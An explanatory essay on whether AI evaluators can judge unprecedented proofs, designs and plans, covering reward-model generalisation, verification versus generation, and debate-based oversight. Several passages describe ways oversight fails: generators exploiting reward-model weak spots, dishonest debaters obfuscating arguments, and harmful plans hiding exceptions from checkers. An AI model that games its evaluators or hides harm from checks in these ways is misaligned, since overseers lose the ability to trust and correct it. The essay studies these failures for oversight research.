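# Familiar Standards, New Results: Can AI Systems Reliably Judge Unprecedented Proofs, Designs and Plans?

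## What is the argument that judgment stays on familiar ground?

AI systems now write proofs, programs, designs and plans that have no close match in their training data. Someone has to judge this work before anyone relies on it, and increasingly the judge is another AI system, or the same one. Some AI researchers think judging the work is safer than producing it. They argue that even new work has to meet old standards. People have been asking for centuries whether a proof is correct, whether a machine does its job and whether a policy hurts anyone, and the text that models train on is full of their questions and answers.

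A recent case gives the argument some pull. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had settled a problem from 1946. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly distance 1 apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős rescaled the grid and got n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this is only slightly faster than n itself. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and most experts believed him. The model proved that some do: for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n, there is an arrangement with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. (The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.)

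Erdős's grid amounts to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced them with richer number systems from algebraic number theory, a field that few people had thought relevant to the question. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, verified the argument, shortened it and traced its parts in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Many of the parts were already in the literature. The new step was to let the degree of the number system (its dimension over the ordinary fractions) grow without limit, and to use the result to place points in a plane. Although the method was new, the first thing anyone wanted to know about it was the familiar question of whether it was correct.

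An *artifact* is anything a system produces that someone can judge, such as a proof, program, design, research idea or plan. The *criterion* is the standard of judgment, such as correctness, fit to a stated goal, or human welfare. The *generator* is the system, or the part of it, that produces artifacts, and the *evaluator* is whatever applies a criterion to an artifact and returns a verdict or a score. OpenAI's model generated the unit distance proof and the mathematicians evaluated it, but a program or a trained model can also be an evaluator.

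A model's *training distribution* is the range and frequency of the cases it trained on. A case is on-distribution if it resembles them, and a *distribution shift* is a difference between the training cases and the ones the model now gets. If the inputs are single numbers, anyone can see whether a new one falls among the old ones. Resemblance is harder to judge for text, because researchers have no agreed measure of distance, and a long proof can look ordinary line by line while having no precedent as a whole.

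### Where the dispute began

The argument grew out of a dispute about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. In 2022 two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) claimed that a system's capabilities will carry over to unfamiliar circumstances better than its alignment will. One of them, Nate Soares, expects that some AI system will eventually master physics, bioengineering and psychology far outside its training distribution, but that the good behaviour its developers had seen until then will not carry over. He reasons that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so almost any training makes a system more competent. But he thinks that this competence could serve many different goals, and that nothing pushes the system's goals towards human preferences as strongly. Soares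 says he is summarising a position more than arguing for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, partly by analogy with human evolution and partly on the grounds that facts correct mistaken beliefs in a way that they do not correct misdirected values. He also argues that people cannot tell from inspecting a very capable system's output whether its consequences will be good, because the system searches options that people never consider and its outputs act through a world that nobody fully understands.

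Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, answered in 2024 that the ranking should be reversed. Millidge started from a passing remark in a paper on training language models that the reward model usually generalises better than the model that learns from it. A *reward model* is trained on human or AI preferences to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model or to pick among that model's outputs. It is an evaluator in the terms above, and Millidge gives five reasons to expect evaluators to generalise well.

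One piece of evidence is that reward models are easy to build. Developers often get a usable evaluator by attaching a small network, even a single linear layer, to a large language model and training it briefly. Millidge also thinks that language models judge ethical situations about as well as people do. The small size of the attached network is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the network takes the language model's internal states as input, so the evaluator includes both. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a detailed recipe for training language models on preferences, built its evaluators from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used one to train a generator of the same size.

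Another reason is that an evaluator can assume the worst and reject when it is unsure, whereas a generator has to explore and to balance exploring against playing safe. Rejecting when unsure works only if the evaluator's doubt rises when its errors do, and the harm falls mostly on new work. A cautious referee of the unit distance proof would have had a strong reason to doubt it, because generations of experts had believed the opposite. Failing an artifact that meets the criterion is a *false rejection*, and passing one that fails the criterion is a *false acceptance*. Millidge's rule reduces false acceptances but causes more false rejections, which may be a good trade for an AI system with great power but is less clearly one for research.

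Millidge's third reason is that, for many problems, complexity theory suggests that checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one. Fourth, Millidge argues that people fail because they do not know what they want or cannot get it, and rarely because they mistake a bad situation for a good one. The last reason is that small children have firm and accurate views about what they want, even in situations new to them, years before they can get much of it.

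The observations about people are plausible, but they are about judging *outcomes* that have already happened or that somebody has described, whereas an evaluator of a plan is given only the plan. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, Steven Byrnes (2025) uses himself to illustrate the optimists' point. He has no idea how to make a super-plague, and he is firmly against making one. But the phrase "super-plague" already describes the outcome, and recognizing that outcome is the hard part of the judgment. If he were given an unfamiliar genetic sequence with no description of what it does, he could not use his opposition to plagues to decide whether to be alarmed.

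All five reasons rest on the idea that a model learning to predict human text also learns human values with almost no extra effort, because people write about their values constantly. Learning to act effectively in the world from text is much harder. Millidge also acknowledges some open problems. A generator trained directly against a reward model may find that model's weak spots, nobody has settled whose values a system should have, and Millidge does not claim to understand exactly how to instil them in an agent.

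The two camps disagree partly because they use "alignment" differently. Millidge mostly means the ability to judge outcomes, while Soares means what a system pursues. Soares grants that future systems will judge moral questions very well, and he wrote in advance that good performance on moral dilemmas would be little evidence either way. Byrnes also locates the disagreement in a system's motivation. The optimists say that a system with a robust motivation to be helpful can apply it to a very wide range of situations, and the pessimists ask what makes the motivation robust.

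### Four premises

Millidge did not set the argument out in steps, so the version below is a reconstruction. It covers proofs and designs as well as the value judgments that Millidge mainly had in mind.

1. Coverage: the training data cover the criteria well.
2. Accuracy: the system can apply those criteria accurately to new artifacts.
3. Ease: judging is easier than producing, so judgment stays reliable further from the training data than production does.
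4. Action: the system acts on its judgments.

If all four hold, a system will still reliably judge which of its outputs are correct, useful or harmful, and will act on those judgments, however strange the outputs become.

The coverage premise is the easiest to grant, because correctness, usefulness and harm are among the most discussed subjects. But the data contain those criteria only as people applied them to past artifacts, so judging anything new depends on the accuracy premise. Millidge offers little direct support for that premise. The observation that models judge ethical situations about as well as people do covers only situations that people have already written down.

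Byrnes may offer better support, although his own conclusions are mostly pessimistic. Human mathematicians built modern mathematics without programs to check their proofs. They relied on what he calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together, which improved with use even though no outside authority marked their answers. So it is possible for an evaluator to keep judging well as the artifacts move further from anything it started with. Byrnes wrote that the AI models then publicly available could judge plausibility to a degree but could not build on their own judgments in this open-ended way. His essay predates the unit distance proof by more than a year, and he warned readers that newer AI systems might make it outdated.

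The ease premise is only a comparison between judging and producing, which is not enough to show that judging is reliable. Suppose a generator finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, and an evaluator gives the right verdict on 95% of correct proofs and 95% of wrong ones. The evaluator is much better at its job than the generator. Yet out of a thousand attempts, it will accept about fifty wrong proofs and, most of the time, the one correct proof. Roughly 98% of what it accepts is therefore wrong. Judging can stay reliable further from familiar ground than producing does and still fail on the artifacts the generator actually produces.

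None of the five reasons bears directly on the action premise. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* shows why that premise needs separate support, since training a model on plenty of text about good conduct had only a local effect on its own conduct. Between the model's initial training on general text and its final tuning, the researchers gave it documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The choice of documents affected its behaviour in tests close to those documents, but the difference largely disappeared in more realistic chat and agent tests. OpenAI presents these as early negative results, and other versions of the method may do better.

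### Why a familiar criterion can come with an unfamiliar input

Good coverage of a criterion does not guarantee accurate verdicts, because an evaluator judges an artifact a by a criterion c, and its verdict, E(c, a), depends on both. The frequencies of the pairs in its training data have two parts: how often each criterion comes up, P(c), and how often each artifact comes up under that criterion, P(a | c). The claim that the data cover correctness or human welfare well is about P(c), but a proof by a new method changes P(a | c). The evaluator then has to judge a pair unlike any in its training data, even though the criterion is familiar.

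Research on reward models makes nearly the same division. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes a prompt shift, in which the questions differ from those in training, from a response shift, in which the questions stay the same but the responses come from a different source. A new generator, or further training of the old one, is enough to cause a response shift. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, makes the same distinction and adds a domain shift, as when an evaluator trained on mathematics has to score answers about history. The survey counts harder questions of a known type as a shift in the questions.

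The unit distance proof was a response shift in this sense, because the question was eighty years old but the response was unlike any earlier attempt. Arguments based on the age of the question ("people have always asked whether proofs are correct") address only prompt shift. There is some evidence that response shift lowers accuracy more. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tested shifts in the prompt, the response and both. In the figures that Liu and colleagues quote, accuracy fell further when the experimenters put random words into the responses than when they translated the prompts into other languages. But random words are noise, unlike a brilliant new proof, so this is weak evidence of how an evaluator will treat real novelty.

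People show the same pattern, which suggests that it is not peculiar to today's models. Two of the nine mathematicians who commented on the proof had the same criterion in mind but differed greatly in how well they could apply it. Daniel Litt knew the relevant number theory, so OpenAI asked him to check the proof, and he soon convinced himself that it was right. Timothy Gowers has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and runs a research group on automatic theorem proving. He wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, and commented on other things. Gowers understands what "correct" means as well as Litt does, but he lacked knowledge about this particular proof.

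A familiar criterion can be enough to judge an unfamiliar artifact if the criterion breaks down into small checks that look the same for every artifact. The evaluator must be able to do every check, and the checks together must establish that the criterion is met. The correctness of a fully formal proof can be checked this way. Human welfare almost certainly can't, because a plan can do harm even when each of its steps is harmless. The informal proofs that mathematicians publish are somewhere in between, and whether they can be judged this way depends on the evaluator.

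### One proof, three evaluators

The unit distance proof could first go to a *formal checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by rule from what came before. The best known is the core of Lean, a system for writing mathematics in a strict logical language. Both the theorem and the proof must be written in that language. The checker has no record of what proofs usually look like, so an unusual method cannot cause it to make a mistake. Byrnes describes such a program as a source of perfect judgment, which is about right for the steps of the proof.

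Lean can't check whether the translation into formal language matches what the mathematicians meant. The theorem asserts that there are a fixed ε above zero and a sequence of point sets, growing without limit, in which every set P has at least |P|^(1 + ε) unit distances, where |P| is the number of points. If the translator leaves out "growing without limit", the centre and corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1 are enough to prove the formal statement. Those seven points have twelve unit distances, six along the sides and six from the centre to the corners, and 12 is more than 7^1.27. A sequence that repeats this one set forever satisfies the statement, so Lean will correctly accept the proof, although the statement is of no interest. New work probably runs more risk of this mistake than old work, since it tends to need definitions that few people have used before. But someone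 can find the mistake by comparing the formal statement with the informal theorem, without following the proof.

When a language model referees the same proof, it reads ordinary text consisting of the theorem, the proof as a mathematician would write it, and an instruction to decide whether the proof is correct. It then writes a critique, followed by a verdict. The instruction states the criterion, but what the model does with that instruction depends on the proofs and criticisms it trained on.

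Such a referee would have no trouble with some steps in this proof. In the version that Alon and colleagues wrote out, one step requires a certain group to be infinite. The group has five generators and at most six relations. A standard theorem of Golod and Shafarevich guarantees that a group of this type is infinite if the number of relations is no more than a quarter of the square of the number of generators. A quarter of 25 is 6.25, so six relations are allowed. Elsewhere the proof takes a lattice, a regular array of points in a space of very many dimensions, and projects it onto a plane. The projection must send different lattice points to different places, or the count of points and distances would be wrong. A referee has to follow this particular argument to see that the proof needs this condition and that the number systems in question satisfy it, and memory of earlier work on unit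 distances will not help much.

A language model judging a novel proof may accept a bad step because the prose around it reads like the prose around good ones, or reject a good proof because the conclusion contradicts the literature. Gowers admits that it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture, and he believes that most others felt the same. A model trained before May 2026 had that consensus in its training data along with the definition of a valid proof, and nothing guarantees that it will judge by the definition rather than the consensus. It helps that the model can work through an argument before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues conclude that evaluators that write out a critique usually handle unfamiliar material better than those that only return a score.

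A reward model of the common type reads a prompt and a proof and outputs one number as a score. It has no instruction to check correctness, so its criterion comes entirely from its training pairs. For each pair of responses to a prompt p, a person or another model has marked the better one, a⁺, and the worse one, a⁻. Training reduces −log σ(R(p, a⁺) − R(p, a⁻)), where R is the score and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Because this depends only on the difference between the two scores, the model learns to reward whatever set the better responses apart from the worse ones. That will include correctness if whoever marked the pairs could recognise it, but it will also include other things. The two reward models examined for *RLHF Workflow* both favoured longer responses to some degree. The same researchers also trained an evaluator that reads two responses side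 by side, and they shuffled the order in training because it might otherwise have learned to prefer whichever response came first.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested more directly what reward models' scores depend on. Deleting the problem statement from the input hardly changed the scores, but altering numbers in the solution or disrupting the flow of its reasoning changed them a great deal. The researchers conclude that reward models mainly measure whether a solution is coherent, and may be better at ranking responses than at verifying logic. An evaluator like that should score a fluent proof of the wrong theorem about as highly as a fluent proof of the right one. It might score the unit distance proof well or badly, because a valid argument in an unusual order can look disrupted, while an invalid argument in the usual order does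 not.

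## Is checking a result easier than producing it?

Millidge's case for the ease premise, that judging is easier than producing, relies on complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. A standard problem in that field is to decide whether a map of towns and roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once, called a Hamiltonian cycle. Twenty towns have about 6 × 10^16 circular orders, and if roads are scarce, perhaps none of them works. But anyone given a proposed trip can check it in a minute by confirming that every town appears once and that each of the twenty roads exists.

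The trip is a *certificate*, extra information that comes with an answer and makes it easy to check. A yes-or-no problem is in the class *P* if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. It is in the class *NP* if there is a polynomial-time checker V such that, for every input x,

the answer to x is yes if and only if V(x, y) = 1 for some certificate y,

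where the length of y is at most polynomial in the length of x. A true "yes" always has a short certificate that passes, and a false one never does. Whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols is also an NP problem, with the proof as the certificate and a program like Lean's core as V.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because V can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. If P ≠ NP, at least one problem in NP has answers that are easy to check but, in the worst case, hard to find. The round-trip problem would be one of these, because a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Most researchers expect P ≠ NP, but The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the question as unsolved at the end of November. A few days earlier, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI had proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP.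 The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that people in the field have seen VP ≠ VNP as a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture from 1999, was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm can reduce the exponent below some fixed fraction of n. In October 2026 two AI-found algorithms disproved it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, still consider a weaker hypothesis plausible, that no algorithm gets down to 2^(n^(1 − ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. In practice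 the gap between finding and checking has hardly changed. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of Anthropic's type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

An evaluator needs checking to be easy. Solutions to NP problems are easy to check by definition, whether or not P = NP, so an evaluator can mostly ignore that question. It matters more whether the judgments people want from AI systems resemble NP problems at all.

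### Programs that halt

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that for many problems, checking a result is not easier than producing it. His *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that because NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, P ≠ NP supports only the claim that verification is easier than generation *among problems where verification is easy*. He finds that claim much less impressive.

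His counterexample is about programs that halt, or eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints a word will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Suppose a program H could always decide this. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input, then loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts. H is therefore wrong about D, so a program that always decides correctly cannot exist.

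A program that halts does have a certificate of sorts, the record of its run. But no formula that a computer could evaluate limits how long that record may be, whereas NP requires certificates to be short.

A commenter on Wentworth's post gives an example in which checking is harder than producing, though neither is impossible in principle. A computer can quickly make a semiprime, which is a product of two primes, by finding two 1000-digit primes and multiplying them. As far as anyone knows, someone who receives only the product, a number of about 2000 digits, has no practical way to tell that it is a semiprime except to factor it, which is hopeless at that size. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) also uses semiprimes, but to show how easy checking can be, because a computer can test a proposed pair of factors in a split second. Recognising a semiprime therefore becomes easy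 once its maker, who had the factors from the start, shares them.

Both counterexamples also let the generator choose its own object, whereas the solver in the round-trip problem must use a map that somebody else supplies. If both sides face the same question, checking can't be harder than solving, because the checker can always solve the question itself. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a similar result for software in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. Their analyser takes a program and must find a true statement about it, while their verifier also takes a proposed statement and answers "true" or "don't know". Any analyser can be turned into an equally powerful verifier, but no general method turns verifiers into analysers when there are infinitely many statements to choose from. An AI system that writes a plan only partly chooses its own object, because other people set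 the goal but the system picks the plan, including all the features that nobody asked about.

### Sending it back

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human preferences, replied that most people get the intuition from ordinary experience, not from P and NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared the halting example to an order for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile 6.0000001 inches tall would be very hard to check, but the customer can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can ask for a different program.

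Computability theory is more compatible with this reply than the halting example suggests. Cousot and colleagues also prove a version of Rice's theorem, which implies that no verifier can confirm every true statement about what programs do without ever confirming a false one. But a verifier can avoid confirming false statements if it answers "don't know" often enough, which is Christiano's policy of sending things back, though it will then reject some true statements too.

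Wentworth answered that borderline cases are only part of the problem. A verifier has to handle whatever it receives, and an adversary will look for a bad artifact that doesn't seem borderline, so the verifier won't know to ask for another attempt. He also thinks everyday experience is a biased sample, because people mostly outsource work that is easy to check. In his view, reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. He expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence.

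Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That seems right for work that comes in many pieces, where catching one bad piece can discredit the producer. It is much less reassuring for a single plan that could do irreversible damage.

Christiano agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw anywhere in the code and a defender has to search all of it. But he then applied the original idea to the search for flaws. If someone correctly claims that the code has a particular flaw, the claim is quite easy to confirm. One AI system can therefore search for flaws in another's work while people check what it finds. The alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly says in *Supervising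 AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding bugs in a large code base, but if a model points to a possible bug, they can tell much more easily whether it is real.

Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that stays hard to recognise even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth thought such examples would be hard to notice, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they don't exist. He mentioned juries, which he thought often can't follow when one lawyer exposes a mistake in another's case. A commenter replied that juries may instead have unclear instructions, or ignore them. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. In software, anyone who has found a vulnerability can also demonstrate it by using it to attack the system.

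Each of them can claim support from the history of mathematics. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Once he had shown them where it was, they could easily confirm it. So Christiano's second reply moves the hard part of checking to whoever searches for flaws. Another commenter objected that people can go on finding and fixing problems forever without ever having good reason to believe that none are left.

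### Demanding a proof

Others in the thread thought the generator in the halting example should have had to back up its claim. One of them suggested making the generator supply a proof that its program halts, and sending back any program whose proof is too hard to check. The semiprime problem also goes away if the maker has to supply the factors. Many websites go further and restrict what the generator can produce. It is hard to tell whether HTML is harmless, so these sites have users write in a simpler formatting language that makes harmful content much easier to rule out.

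Checking a result is easier than producing it when a simple check exists. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about university mathematics, calls such checks bounded. Its examples of unbounded checks include deciding whether a growth process is exponential or logistic, and whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible. Unbounded checks take about as much competence as producing the answer, and often more, because a plausible mistake is easier to avoid than to spot. Writing a proof in a formal language makes checking its steps bounded, but nobody knows how to do that for most designs and plans. Strictly requiring proof would therefore reject nearly all of them, including the good ones.

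### A plan that works and a plan that does no harm

Suppose an AI system plans how six trucks can deliver vaccines to forty clinics by Friday. To claim that the plan reaches its goal is to claim that a schedule meeting the deadline *exists*. The schedule is the certificate, and anyone can check it by adding up the driving times. The check is reliable only if those times are accurate, but someone can check them too.

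The claim that the plan has no serious harmful effect covers every effect it might have, so no single example can establish it. One counterexample would refute it, such as finding that the trucks come from a service that delivers food to housebound patients. The same difference applies to software. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Instagram as an example of something easy to check, because it took engineers years to build and any user can quickly see whether it works. Users can see that photos load, but using the site can't show them that it never leaks anyone's data.

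Universal claims like these belong to a complexity class called *co-NP*, in which "no" answers have short certificates. "This map has no round trip" is an example, since a single round trip proves it false. Most researchers believe that some true claims in co-NP have no short certificates. That would imply P ≠ NP, but a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle it. A commenter on Wentworth's post described the question of whether a plan is free of a hidden, world-ending message as "more co-NPish than NP-ish". The commenter added that checking whether some actions are the first half of a strategy to take over the world might be more like PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes questions about games, such as whether a player can force a win whatever the opponent replies at each turn. These are analogies, because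 nobody has a formal definition of harm or a complete list of a plan's effects.

Still, some universal claims have short certificates. One example is the claim that every round trip on a certain map, however long, uses an even number of roads. There may be too many trips to list, but suppose someone can divide the towns into two groups so that every road runs from one group to the other. Each road then switches groups, so any trip that ends where it began must use an even number of roads. The division covers every trip at once, much as a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases. Designers can sometimes get a similar guarantee for a plan by limiting what it has access to. If the delivery system can pay only from an account that holds $10,000 and allows no overdraft, it can't spend more than that, whatever else it does. No one has found a similar limit that rules out all serious harm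 and still leaves the plan able to do much.

### Letting two systems argue

Another way to check a universal claim is to question whoever makes it. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier, who asks partly random questions. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and a dishonest one must have little chance of getting a false claim accepted. Around 1990, complexity theorists proved that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains co-NP, so a sufficiently powerful prover can convince a weak verifier that a map has no round trip, even if no short certificate exists.

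That theorem requires a computation whose inner workings can be analyzed mathematically, and human judgment can't be analyzed this way. Theorists model it as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that the classical theorem does not extend to computations that consult an oracle, and that no interactive proof can efficiently verify all such computations. If the result depends on every one of a million human answers, the verifier may have to check all million.

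In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover. In a *debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a weak judge picks the winner. The three researchers proved that debate covers all of PSPACE even when an oracle is involved. Debate turns Christiano's second reply to Wentworth into a game in which one side claims that there is no flaw, the other has to point to one, and the judge rules only on that one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, the author traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows until it is about which version of a library the live system uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest.

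The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters can run into the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into many hard subclaims, and the honest opponent knows that one of them must be false but cannot find out which. Chen and colleagues point out that debate also needs two systems of equal ability and at least one truthful debater, so it works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

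Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the obfuscation problem by having the opponent assign a probability to every subclaim instead of finding the false one. The prover must then show that one of the probabilities is wrong. This method requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. Stability is easy to define incorrectly. The first version of the work did so, which left an error in the main theorem until three researchers, who later joined as co-authors, found and fixed it.

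*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much stability helps in checking a claim. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and a debater, Alice, says two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. Her opponent, Bob, then has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of her supporting papers at random. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error is enough to make it false, and Bob may have to check all 50.

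The relevant measure is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, which is 4 for the two-thirds majority and n for a claim that needs all n of its subclaims to be true. If the debaters break the claim down through d levels, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so Bob needs on the order of ρ^d runs. With five levels and 99 subclaims per claim, that is about a thousand runs for two-thirds majorities and about 9.5 billion if every subclaim has to be true. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do fundamentally better.

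The paper does not discuss harmful plans, but the measure is easy to apply to them. The claim that a plan has no serious harmful effect is true only if each of n possible harms is absent, so ρ = n, and an opponent with no idea where the harm might be must check them all. The claim that the plan does one particular harm has ρ = 1. Even n is optimistic, because it assumes that somebody has listed every possible harm. The protocol requires people to confirm that the subclaims, if true, settle the original claim, but a new kind of plan may do a kind of harm that nobody thought to list.

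Some newer protocols do without the honest opponent but need something similar to stability. Chen and colleagues consider *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A false result then requires more than that fraction of the answers to be false, so a random sample of about 1/ε answers will probably include a false one. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by resetting an AI prover to a saved state between questions, so that it can't fit its answers to earlier ones. In a small test with an image classifier as the oracle, their verifier typically needed about 76 answers to check computations that used up to 67 million.

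Chen and colleagues argue that anything based on human judgment ought to be robust, because people make mistakes, and they suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would help with random mistakes, but not with a harm that everyone overlooks. Asking more people also cannot make the claim "no serious harm" robust, because one fatal effect among a million harmless ones makes it false.

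The theorems also assume that the judge's answers are correct. If a judge assesses 99% of steps correctly and its mistakes are independent, a sound argument with 100 steps will pass all of them only about 37% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

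### Which judgments are easier

Checking a result remains easier than producing it when the generator can provide a short certificate, such as a formal proof, a pair of factors or a delivery schedule, or when a critic can point to a specific flaw. A claim that would hold even if a few answers were wrong is nearly as easy to check, because a small random sample is enough to test it. Novelty does little to make checking harder in these cases, because division can check the factors of a number nobody has seen before, and a very odd schedule can still be checked against its constraints.

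Checking a result loses its advantage over producing it when a single hidden exception would overturn the verdict and no method rules out all the exceptions at once. This happens when judging whether arbitrary code is secure or whether a plan that could affect anything is harmless. It also happens with an informal proof until someone formalises it, because one bad step invalidates the proof. In all these cases, the evaluator has to search for the exception or rely on a learned sense of what flawed work looks like.

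## Do learned evaluators stay accurate on outputs unlike their training data?

An evaluator learns to recognize flawed work from examples, so it may fail on work that resembles none of them. A generator trained against an evaluator tends to find such failures, but evaluators also make mistakes on work that was not made to fool them. Researchers measure those mistakes by training an evaluator on one kind of material and testing it on another.

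The results depend partly on what the evaluator has to judge. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) describes three kinds of *generation-verification gap*, the difference between how well a system judges answers and how well it produces them. A factual gap resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it out of a list. A computational gap arises with problems like the round trip. An aesthetic gap exists when people can recognise great prose but could never write it. The paper studies factual gaps because a fact can be traced to the sentences it was learned from, whereas skill at computation seems to come from many scattered examples and nobody has an objective measure of taste.

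### Recognising a fact before recalling it

The researchers invented facts that no model could have seen, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They used 25 facts in each of six subjects, including medicine and politics, with ten paraphrases of each fact. They trained eight open models on the paraphrases, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then asked each model to name the cure, and to judge both the right cure and a wrong one. The judging score averaged the accuracy on right and wrong answers, so a model that always answered yes would get 50%.

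Every model learned to judge before it learned to produce. For part of the training, a model could judge a cure well above chance but almost never name it. More training usually closed the gap, though the smaller Phi model kept one throughout. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to name the cure collapsed, while their ability to judge it declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in the larger models. This supports the ease premise, since judging needed less data than producing and lasted longer. One likely reason is that judging takes only a yes or no, whereas naming the cure means getting a whole sequence of letters right.

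The models were worse at judging when a fact changed. The researchers rewrote the paraphrases to give a different cure and continued the training. The models then named the new cure, but when asked to judge, they also accepted the old one, which the new text had not ruled out. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state, and it could matter for any result that overturns an earlier belief. A model trained on news of the unit distance disproof might correctly answer that Erdős's conjecture is false and still accept a paper that assumes it is true.

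Commercial models showed much the same pattern. The researchers couldn't control what those models had trained on, so they chose facts that the web covers to very different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Where coverage was very thin, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models could neither state a fact nor judge it. With more coverage they could judge facts that they often failed to state, and with a lot of coverage they could do both. They never fully reached that last stage with the lottery numbers for any year.

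NBA games from around 2013 fell in the middle. With reasoning set to low, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model judges each claim separately, it will accept only the right claim in about 70% of cases, only the wrong claim in about 2%, and both or neither in the rest.

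The advantage of judging therefore disappears when there is too little training data. No training data cover a brand-new artifact, so an evaluator that relied only on recall would have no advantage in judging one. But a mathematician can check a proof that nobody has seen before by knowing its components and working out whether they fit together. Davidson and colleagues deliberately used facts that require only recall. That is probably also why letting the commercial models reason for longer did not improve their verdicts overall, since reasoning cannot recover a fact such as a lottery number.

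### Learning to check without learning to solve

Round trips on a map are a better test of judging without recall. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) built two types of reward model from a language model with one billion parameters and trained them to rank valid round trips above invalid ones. On test maps, one type ranked 98% of the pairs correctly and the other 99%. The more accurate type can also produce trips itself, but it produced no valid ones, even for the maps it had trained on.

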